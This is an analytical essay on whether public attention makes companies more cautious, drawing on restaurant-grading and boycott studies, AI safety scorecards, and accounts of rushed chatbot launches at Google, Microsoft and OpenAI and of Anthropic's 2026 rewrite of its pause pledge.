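*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied 13,544 restaurants before and after letter grades for hygiene were introduced. Before the grades, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score did not affect its revenue. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The grades also raised inspection scores by about 5%. Inspectors might have become more lenient once a grade could damage a business, so Jin and Leslie also examined hospital records, and found that the grades reduced admissions for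 foodborne illness by 20%.

Officials and commentators often cited the illness result when other cities were considering grades, but it did not hold up under closer study. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to more than twenty-five. It found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began. Illness then fell sharply across Southern California, including in counties that had not changed their restaurant grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, they found almost the same "effect", even though there were no new grades to cause it.

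In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but acknowledged that the decline in Los Angeles was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) questioned whether one county's policy could have reduced illness by a fifth across the whole region at once.

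Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still reason to think that diners responded to the grades and that restaurants tried to earn better ones. It is uncertain whether fewer people became ill. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues wrote that better research designs could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions. The evidence from New York City is more encouraging. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study in which salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began. But that study also compares one place with its surroundings, so the fall could be due to something else that changed in the city at the same time.

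Restaurant grades also help separate the effect of a known name from the effect of good information. In *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), Jin and Leslie found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, though franchised branches tended to rely on the chain's good name without doing their share to maintain it. Hygiene still improved significantly when grading began, so reputation alone had not been enough, even in a business with many repeat customers.

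### Why fame makes a company a target

A well-known company may have more to lose from the same fault. *The liability of good reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) examined car recalls in the United States from 1975 to 1999 and found that highly reputed makers suffered a larger market penalty. Buyers may have expected more of them. The penalty was smaller for makers with few rivals of equal reputation and for specialists with a focused product identity. By this logic, a chatbot company should fear a scandal more if its users can easily switch to an equally respected rival. But Rhee and Haunschild measured how the market reacted to defects, and a larger penalty does not prove that the makers then built safer cars.

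Fame also affects whom activists criticise. The sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child studied 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies during the campaigns against sweatshops between 1993 and 2000. Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are "Named and Shamed" by Activists* (2014) reports that activists tended to target companies that were large, had prominent brands or had good reputations. A company with all three was almost certain to become a target. Bartley said that activists could credibly have accused nearly all the large clothing firms of benefiting from sweatshops, but they named only a few. Relying heavily on foreign factories did not necessarily make a company a more likely target.

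King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, found that firms with a reputation for social responsibility were more likely to face boycotts, perhaps because misconduct is more noticeable in a company that has promised to behave well. Anthropic might face the same risk.

These findings support part of the scrutiny effect, since they suggest that well-known companies are watched more closely and punished more severely. They also reveal a weakness in it, because the threat of criticism encourages a company to be careful only if careful companies are criticized less. If activists choose targets mainly for their fame, a famous company gains less by behaving well, and an obscure one can behave badly with little risk. The clothing campaigns may not have been quite so indiscriminate. Bartley told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he and Child suspected that companies built around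 brands and marketing were more ruthless with their suppliers than other companies were, but they had not measured this.

### Concessions and image work

Studies of boycotts examine how companies respond to public criticism. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and the effect was stronger if their reputation had recently declined. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. In 2001, for example, Toyota withdrew an advertisement that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had called racially stereotyped, and announced it would spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses.

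Other companies respond by working on their image. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television programmes that it considered indecent, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional values on television. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) compared 221 boycotted firms with 221 others of similar size and reputation, counting their press releases about good works such as charity, disaster relief and environmental programmes. The boycotted firms issued an average of 2.4 in the six months before a boycott and 3.4 in the six months after it. The other firms showed no such rise.

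None of the later press releases mentioned the boycott. McDonnell and King interpret them as an attempt to dilute the bad news without drawing attention to it. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of such releases. Firms in the top third of *Fortune* magazine's reputation ranking issued them at a 30% higher rate than firms in the middle third. Firms that had issued many before were also more likely to issue more, although the most reputable of these seemed to feel that their past good works already protected them.

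Press coverage therefore predicted both real concessions and efforts to improve the company's image, in boycotts from the same years. This makes it risky to judge a company's caution by what it announces after a scandal. An AI company under criticism could publicise its medical research or a donation to schools without fixing the fault that caused the criticism. Neither study of boycotts is a true experiment. Newspapers may give more coverage to boycotts that already look likely to succeed, and both samples leave out boycotts that the major newspapers ignored.

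Companies may also learn to ignore criticism. King told Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research that, with so many campaigns against companies, a firm might do better to wait until the news coverage shifts to other stories.

### Which AI faults meet the conditions

Publicity seems to have worked best when a credible source identified a specific fault at a named business, other people could trust or verify the finding, and somebody could punish the business for it. OSHA's press releases and the restaurant grades met all these conditions, but boycotts often met only some. The accusers had an interest in the outcome, and the dispute was sometimes about values rather than a measurable fault. A company in such a dispute can hope to regain public goodwill through other good works, but publicizing its charity would do much less for an employer whose workers want guardrails.

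No single study varied all these conditions, and the comparison between strong and weak unions came closest to testing one of them. The conditions do agree with the game-theoretic result that coverage rewards safe development only if it is accurate and enough people act on it. Everyday chatbot faults meet these conditions much better than rare, severe dangers do.

| Condition | Everyday chatbot fault | Rare, severe danger |
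|---|---|---|
| Others can verify it | Often, by asking the same question | Seldom, because tests may require experts and special access |
| A credible source reports it | Reporters, researchers and users can | Often only the developer or an evaluator it has admitted |
| The public knows who is responsible | Yes for a company's own chatbot, less often for a model inside another firm's product | Perhaps only after the harm has happened |
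| Somebody can make the company pay | Users can switch to a rival | Many potential victims are not customers, so staff and governments matter more |

Google's advice to put glue in pizza sauce met every condition in the middle column. Other everyday faults are harder to expose. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so a reader may not be able to reproduce an alarming screenshot. A slight bias across thousands of answers may also go unnoticed, because no single answer looks wrong.

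The workplace study suggests that publicity could do more about severe dangers than the table implies. Fatal accidents are rare at any one workplace, but OSHA could issue a press release about a missing guardrail before anyone died, because it had a written standard and an inspector who could check it. The equivalent for an AI company would be a skipped safety test, an evaluation that ended too early, or poor security around a dangerous model. Reporters could cover such lapses before a disaster, but only if somebody independent had the right to look for them and a clear standard to judge them by. Safety frameworks provide some standards, but each company writes its own framework and can change it, as Anthropic did in early 2026.

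Grades for AI safety could lead developers to concentrate on the tests that journalists report and neglect dangers that no published score covers. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie warned that health insurers given report cards might similarly change their behaviour to earn the best grade, even if the criteria were poor.

The larger difficulty in applying these studies to AI is that none of the industries was in a comparable race. A restaurant that spends an extra week cleaning its kitchen does not risk losing its customers for good to a rival that opened first. Publicity about hygiene or guardrails raised the penalty for carelessness without raising the reward for speed, whereas publicity about AI may do both. These studies therefore show the scrutiny effect with little or no competition effect to oppose it.

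The effect of publicity could then depend on what companies see happen to their rivals. Employers became safer after seeing a nearby workplace suffer for violations that OSHA had publicised. In the race experiment, players saw a rival move ahead by being unsafe, and many seem to have done the same. The two settings are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that coverage of a careless launch could make other developers more cautious if the company loses users over it, and less cautious if the launch succeeds.

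## Whether better-known developers have better safety practices

There are only a handful of frontier developers, and outsiders mostly see what these companies choose to publish about their safety work. Several groups of researchers have scored them by writing a list of questions about good practice and searching the public record for answers. If attention makes developers more careful, the better-known ones should tend to score higher.

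### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen technology companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only where they found evidence. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

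OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The average across all 16 companies was 53%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Apple, which signed in July 2024, scored 13%.

The early signatories included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, so these results seem to favour well-known companies. But Apple, one of the most famous companies in the world, came last, although it had only five months to publish evidence. Inflection, a much less famous start-up, signed in the first group and scored 37%.

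The commitments also suited some companies better than others. One is to secure model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. Some of the later signatories largely do not develop models, so they had little to report. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the early signatories' businesses better. A poor fit could also raise a score. Several companies got full marks for watermarking AI-made images and audio because they make neither.

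### Two recurring indexes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers about twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, current harms and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts read evidence collected up to June 3 and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. A company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas.

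The order at the top has hardly changed. In summer 2025 Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. That December the grades were C+, C+ and C, and in July 2026 they were C+, C and C. The lower rankings changed more. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth with a D+, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh with an F. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Mistral, a French one, also failed.

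The Future of Life Institute (2026) hopes that publishing these grades will create "reputational pressure" on companies, so the index is an attempt to use the scrutiny effect. Meta's improvement might be an example of that effect. The company published a more detailed safety framework before the July edition, but so did other developers, and deadlines under European and American laws were approaching.

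*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only how much developers tell the public. It scored 13 companies on 100 items, such as the sources of a model's training data, its known risks and how people use it. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest result since the index began in 2023, and xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for last place with 14 each.

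Scores differed most clearly by type of customer. The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged about 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on the model's risks, so it wants to know about them, whereas ordinary users can do less with such details. If so, a few thousand business customers may do more for openness than hundreds of millions of ordinary users. This explanation also fits Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' game, in which coverage rewards safety only if enough customers act on accurate information.

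The large, famous developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle, with scores between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. If they are right, public attention may stop a company from being among the worst without making it good.

### Grades beside fame and use

OpenAI reports about 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, but companies do not all count users the same way. The table therefore uses the two American surveys from early 2026, in which respondents were asked the same questions about every company or chatbot.

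| Company | Voters who had heard of it | Adults who ever use its chatbot | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency Index, December 2025 | White House commitments, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 96% | 24% | C (2.01) | 41 | 77% |
| Meta | at least 92% | 14% | D+ (1.32) | 31 | 67% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 44% | C (2.28) | 35 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 47% | 6% | C+ (2.66) | 46 | 80% |
| xAI | 15% | 8% | F (0.65) | 14 | did not sign |

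The five companies show no simple relationship between how well known they are and how they score in the AI Safety Index. The correlation between their rankings by number of adult chatbot users and by safety score is zero. Ranking them by name recognition instead gives a correlation of 0.1, which is negligible.

Anthropic is responsible for much of this. Without it, the other four companies fall in the same order on both lists: OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI. Excluding Anthropic would make popular developers look more careful, but it would not be a fair test, since the only reason to exclude it is that it doesn't fit the pattern. With only five companies, any one of them can change the answer.

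### Companies that do not fit

Despite its wide reach, Meta received a D− for current harms in the AI Safety Index, one of its weakest grades. This area covers how a developer's models behave in safety tests, how it protects users' privacy and how it responds to incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers that few Americans use, each received a C−. Reporters and users can see these harms more easily than others, so this comparison fits poorly with the idea that publicity at least gets visible faults fixed. One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues". xAI received an F, and reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including minors.

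This part of the index may be somewhat unfair to famous companies, though, because it counts publicly reported incidents. A product with more users and more reporters watching it will have more of these incidents, even if it is no more dangerous per user. But ChatGPT has far more users than Grok, and OpenAI received a C despite lawsuits over users' suicides.

Anthropic, by contrast, scored 80% on the White House commitments, based on evidence from before 2025, and led the AI Safety Index throughout 2025. Few Americans used Claude even in early 2026, so a large public following cannot explain the company's early practices. As Anthropic became better known in 2026, its overall grade stayed at C+, and one reviewer judged that its weaker promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

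OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. Some developers' frameworks now allow weaker precautions if competitors do not take similar ones. This is good evidence that rivalry affects caution, but it does not show that publicity intensified the rivalry.

IBM does little consumer AI business and had the best transparency score by a wide margin, but its score of 53% on the White House commitments was only average. IBM may also have less to lose from openness than a frontier developer does. It told Wan and colleagues that its flagship model cost about $10 million to build, a small sum in this industry, so rivals would probably find less to copy.

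### The same company before and after

Following one company over time avoids some of the problems of comparing different ones. DeepSeek's rise is close to a natural experiment because the company became famous within days. In January 2025 it released its R1 model, and its app topped download charts in many countries. Before then, it had published detailed papers about how it built its models, but no safety framework.

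DeepSeek became famous but still had no safety framework in June 2026. When Wan and colleagues examined R1 in mid-2025, DeepSeek earned one of the five points for disclosing risks, one of the five for disclosing how it had reduced them, and none of the seven for monitoring the model after release. That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with a safety evaluation that the January version had lacked. The journal's reviewers had asked for more information about safety, and they would have had reason to do so even if few people had heard of R1. DeepSeek did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and its grades in three editions of the institute's AI Safety Index were F, D and F.

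DeepSeek may do more safety work than it publishes, since Chinese law places duties on AI developers and a company can satisfy a regulator without informing the public. But about seventeen months of worldwide attention had little visible effect on what DeepSeek disclosed. This is evidence against public scrutiny having a strong effect, at least on a company that answers mainly to a government and has little need to impress foreign critics.

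OpenAI's record also offers little evidence that better-known developers have better safety practices. ChatGPT's user base roughly doubled in the eight months to July 2025, but OpenAI's score in the Transparency Index fell by 14 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that, among the six companies included in every edition since 2023, Meta and OpenAI dropped from the top two places to the bottom two. But the researchers kept only nine of the original hundred questions unchanged for 2025, so some of the fall reflects a harder test. The new questions could also have favoured some companies over others.

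Moonshot, another Chinese developer, gave up some capability for safety. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The removal counts as caution as defined here because hacking skill is also useful to customers who defend computer systems.

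The sacrifice was limited, because the previous model had scored 33% and the new one was still far better at hacking. Early in November Moonshot also published the weights, which anyone can now download, retrain and run without the company's supervision. There is no evidence that public attention prompted Moonshot's choice of training material. The release came a month after the surge of attention in September, but developers have to choose training material before they train a model, so Moonshot may well have decided before the surge.

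### What the scores reward

All three scorecards depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for a precaution that a company had not made public. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but the researchers could not tell whether a company had poor security or good security that it preferred not to describe. A company might reasonably withhold such details because they could help attackers.

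The scores can also overstate how well a company keeps its commitments. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a step that matched a commitment even if the company also acted against it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses a wider range of evidence, including news reports and safety tests. Still, ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, and a company improves its record on one of them by answering the institute's own survey. All nine companies received a better grade for information sharing than for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic, for example, received a B+ for information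 sharing and a D+ for existential safety. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently check what companies claim. It also says that it looks at how companies assess cybersecurity risks because they seldom reveal what they spend on security.

A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into the scoring process. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their first transparency scores, the companies corrected or added information, and the average score rose by almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points, although its models did not become any safer during those weeks.

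A high score is therefore better evidence that a company explains its precautions than that the precautions work. This matters for the scrutiny effect because attention could easily lead companies to improve their explanations without improving their precautions. A famous company expects questions from reporters, and a well-written policy is an easy way to answer them.

Testing models directly avoids part of the problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced an index that sends models both harmful requests and similar harmless ones. A model scores well if it refuses the harmful requests, even when users try common tricks, and answers the harmless ones. A company gets no points for its documents. But refusing harmful requests is only a small part of caution, and no test of a finished model can show whether its developer delayed the launch or guards the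 weights properly.

### Wealth, age and belief

Wealth could produce a correlation between fame and good scores. In the White House study, the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. The six (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) are well known, but they are also rich enough to pay people to test models, run reward schemes for finding faults and write everything up. The Forum also publishes technical reports that help its members keep such promises. Apple is also rich but scored 13%, so money alone is not enough.

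The companies' ages fit their safety grades better than their fame does. The three that failed in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023, and the other six are older. A young company has had less time to write policies, hire a safety team or set up a channel for whistleblowers, and it may feel more pressure to catch up. Nine companies are too few to prove that age explains the grades, but crediting OpenAI's better grade to its huge user base would require ruling out its eight-year head start on xAI as the cause.

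The founders' beliefs could explain Anthropic's lead, since the company stressed safety long before it was well known. But a founder's concern about safety doesn't reliably lead to good grades either. Elon Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years before he founded xAI, yet the reviewers found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

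## Product launches under competitive pressure, 2022 to 2026

Scorecards depend on what companies publish about their own safety work. Leaked documents and interviews with staff sometimes reveal why a company launched a product when it did, and whether public attention influenced the timing.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a chatbot called LaMDA before ChatGPT appeared, but had let only a small number of people try it. Google had also built a similar system, Meena, in 2020 and judged it too risky to release. At a company meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving "more conservatively", according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) republished. Billions of people used Google's search engine, far more than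 had tried ChatGPT. Dean and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said a mistake would harm Google more because people have to trust its answers.

The two executives were describing the scrutiny effect, but Google had other reasons to wait. Dean also said that the technology was not ready for a wide release, and joked that such a model might claim that elephants lay the largest eggs. An unknown company could have held back for the same reason. Google had a $149 billion search business that a chatbot might undermine. Dean was also answering employees who feared that Google had fallen behind, which gave him some reason to present the delay as prudence.

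The hesitation ended within weeks. Pichai declared a "code red" and brought in Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to review its AI plans. *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, a January 2023 New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald, describes a slide presentation with plans for more than 20 new products that year. The forum post *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI* quotes other Times reporting that Google set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

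When Google lowered its standards, it kept a stricter one for search than for other products. The presentation listed accuracy and safety as priorities for a planned version of the search engine with chatbot features. For other products, Google would try to curb hate speech, dangerous content and misinformation rather than prevent them. Search was the product people used and trusted most, so this difference is consistent with the scrutiny effect.

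Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Employees said Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". Jen Gennai, who led the group that reviewed products against Google's AI principles, told her staff in December 2022 that they might have to compromise to speed up launches. Products still had to score 100% in areas such as child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

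Google's chatbot, Bard, was the main test of the new approach. Employees who tried it before the launch reported that its advice on landing a plane would often lead to a crash, and that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February 2023, one wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch," in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks (*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, republished by Communications Today). Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

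Gennai disputed this account. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks to the document, and a group of senior leaders had then approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and warnings. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether it should go ahead. If so, calling Bard an experiment lowered the public's expectations and also took away the reviewers' say over the launch.

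Comparing Google's behavior over time is a better test of the effect of competition than comparing different companies. Google's wealth, its fame and the law changed little between November 2022 and March 2023, but a rival's product, ChatGPT, had become a sensation. The pressure to respond to ChatGPT's fame outweighed the caution that Google's own fame had encouraged. The case also fits the idea that companies become less careful when they fall behind, although the experimental evidence for that idea was weak.

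The effect of ChatGPT's publicity is hard to separate from the effect of its use. Millions of people trying a chatbot would have alarmed Google even if no newspaper had written about them. Google also kept some of its caution. It released Bard to only some users at first, and some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

### Meta retreats and Microsoft presses ahead

In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts. Scientists showed that it could write convincing nonsense with invented references, and Meta took the demo offline after three days. ChatGPT also invented facts and references, but OpenAI left it online, and it became one of the fastest-growing products in history.

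Public scrutiny quickly made Meta more cautious, but only after it had launched Galactica. Galactica and ChatGPT may have fared differently because of what each company promised. Meta presented Galactica as a tool for scientists, who noticed its errors and had good reason to object to them. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, warned users not to rely on it for anything important. Google followed similar reasoning in calling Bard an experiment. After ChatGPT, every large company could also see how much it might gain by leaving a flawed chatbot online.

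Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. The next month Sam Schillace, one of its technology executives, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about things the company could fix later. According to Communications Today, he argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term "just because they got started first", and that weeks can make the difference. In terms of Gan's model of racing laboratories, he thought a small head start greatly improved the odds of winning. Microsoft restricted the chatbot after users published some of its stranger conversations.

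In 2022, ethics specialists and other employees at Microsoft warned that chatbot technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some thought a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that made things up. Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI, replied that the company had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to search results. She also said six years of work on ethics had allowed Microsoft to move "nimbly and thoughtfully".

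However, much of Microsoft's hurry began before ChatGPT was famous. In 2019 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, that competitors' progress in AI had made him "very, very worried" (Confino, 2024). Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year. In the summer of 2022, Nadella pushed every product team to adopt AI. Microsoft moved most of a large ethics team to other groups that October, a month before ChatGPT came out, and laid off the rest in March 2023. Fear of Google therefore pushed Microsoft to compete in AI years before the public was paying attention, though ChatGPT's success may have made the competition more urgent.

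### Anthropic waits and OpenAI objects

Anthropic could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. In the summer of 2022 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to hold back a powerful model because of the risks, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. The company released Claude to the public in March 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how popular chatbots could be.

*Decoding Intentions*, CSET's 2023 brief on costly signals, uses Anthropic's delayed release as its example of restraint that outsiders can believe. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner argue that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid "stoking the flames of AI hype" and the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. They class the lost revenue as an installment cost, one of their four kinds of costly signal.

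Imbrie and colleagues contrast the delay with the system card OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers welcomed its frank account of the model's risks, but Imbrie and colleagues think it did little to persuade a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety. ChatGPT's release had already prompted rivals to rush, and outsiders judged OpenAI by that as well. A company can therefore undermine a careful signal with an action it didn't intend as a signal.

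The delay is good evidence of caution, though Anthropic may not have realised how much it was giving up, because nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular chatbots would become. Its motive is more informative. If Imbrie and colleagues are right, Anthropic held Claude back partly because it expected attention to make other companies race. That would mean it believed in this effect strongly enough to act on it when very few people had heard of the company. The wait did not prevent the race, because OpenAI launched a chatbot anyway.

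OpenAI saw these events differently. Toner was on its board when she co-wrote the brief. Futurism reported that Altman emailed her that the paper had put the company at risk during an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. OpenAI could also point out that ChatGPT used a version of GPT-3.5, which its business customers already used widely, so launching the chatbot without much ceremony had seemed reasonable. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4, a more capable model, before releasing it.

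In February 2023 The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had rushed out ChatGPT partly because they feared rivals would upstage them with their own chatbots. Helen Toner, a board member at the time of the launch, later said the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", according to Fortune (2024). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after she left, rejected her wider account of events at the company. They cited an outside review, which found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led the previous board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023.

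ChatGPT became famous only after OpenAI launched it, so its fame cannot have caused the launch. At most, OpenAI's leaders hoped for attention or feared that a rival would get it first. OpenAI's later launches are better evidence of how the company behaved under wide public attention.

### Less time for testing

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. The launch was the first big test of the safety framework OpenAI had published the previous December. People familiar with the launch told The Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had invited employees to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

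Two days after the launch, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team for controlling future AI that might surpass humans. He wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (see also Fortune, 2025). By "products" he could have meant anything that brought in revenue, so his complaint does not show whether the pressure came from publicity, investors or rivals. The launch date is more suggestive of a publicity motive. Launching a day before Google's conference made little technical difference, but it allowed OpenAI to take some of Google's headlines. No published document confirms that OpenAI chose the date for this reason.

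In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving employees and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models. Some testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, and one said they had discovered certain dangerous capabilities only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with rivals. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

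Automation could explain some of the fall in testing time from months to days, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. But people often need time to find an unexpected danger, because they must first think of a new way to look for it. Testing time is therefore an imperfect measure of caution, though the fall is too large to dismiss.

Some companies also released models before publishing anything about the models' safety. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o almost three months after the launch. In 2025 Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before it published the model's card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. Late publication weakens the scrutiny effect, because reporters write most of their stories about a model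 in its first days, when outsiders have no safety document to check. It does not prove that the tests were late or poor.

OpenAI's safety work may still have improved overall. Toner testified in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI that the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. This is faint praise, but it carries some weight because she was one of the company's best-known critics. She also said there is no clear-cut way to test a model for safety, which makes it difficult to prove that a particular test was too short.

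### OpenAI's own "code red"

In December 2025, three years after Google's alarm, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. He told employees to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. Google had released its Gemini 3 model the previous month to enthusiastic reviews. *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Shows the Power of Perceptions in the AI Race* links OpenAI's alarm to the rise of Google and Anthropic.

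OpenAI felt threatened by rivals despite ChatGPT's huge user base. Its fame may even have made the threat seem greater, because investors and journalists had come to expect it to lead. A smaller company could have fallen behind a rival on a benchmark without being asked what had gone wrong.

Altman's "code red" memo is weaker evidence about safety. He wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and better suited to each user, and more reliable answers could also be safer. OpenAI gave up revenue by postponing advertisements, but it did not do so to reduce harm, so the delay does not count as caution as defined here. Ten days after the memo, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 with a report on its safety tests. The memo shows that a rival's success could change OpenAI's priorities within days, but not that OpenAI skipped any particular precaution.

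### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if those safeguards were not ready. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced this promise with narrower ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises, in two situations, to delay models that could do or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. If Anthropic clearly leads its competitors, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise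 applies if Anthropic has no clear lead and even one competitor with such a model can't make that argument, which is when the temptation to neglect safety would be greatest.

Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone would not make the world safe. If it paused while others continued, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

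In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Tests had not settled whether models were dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
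- Governments had come to care more about competitiveness and economic growth than about safety.
- Some of the strongest precautions were beyond any one company. The research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

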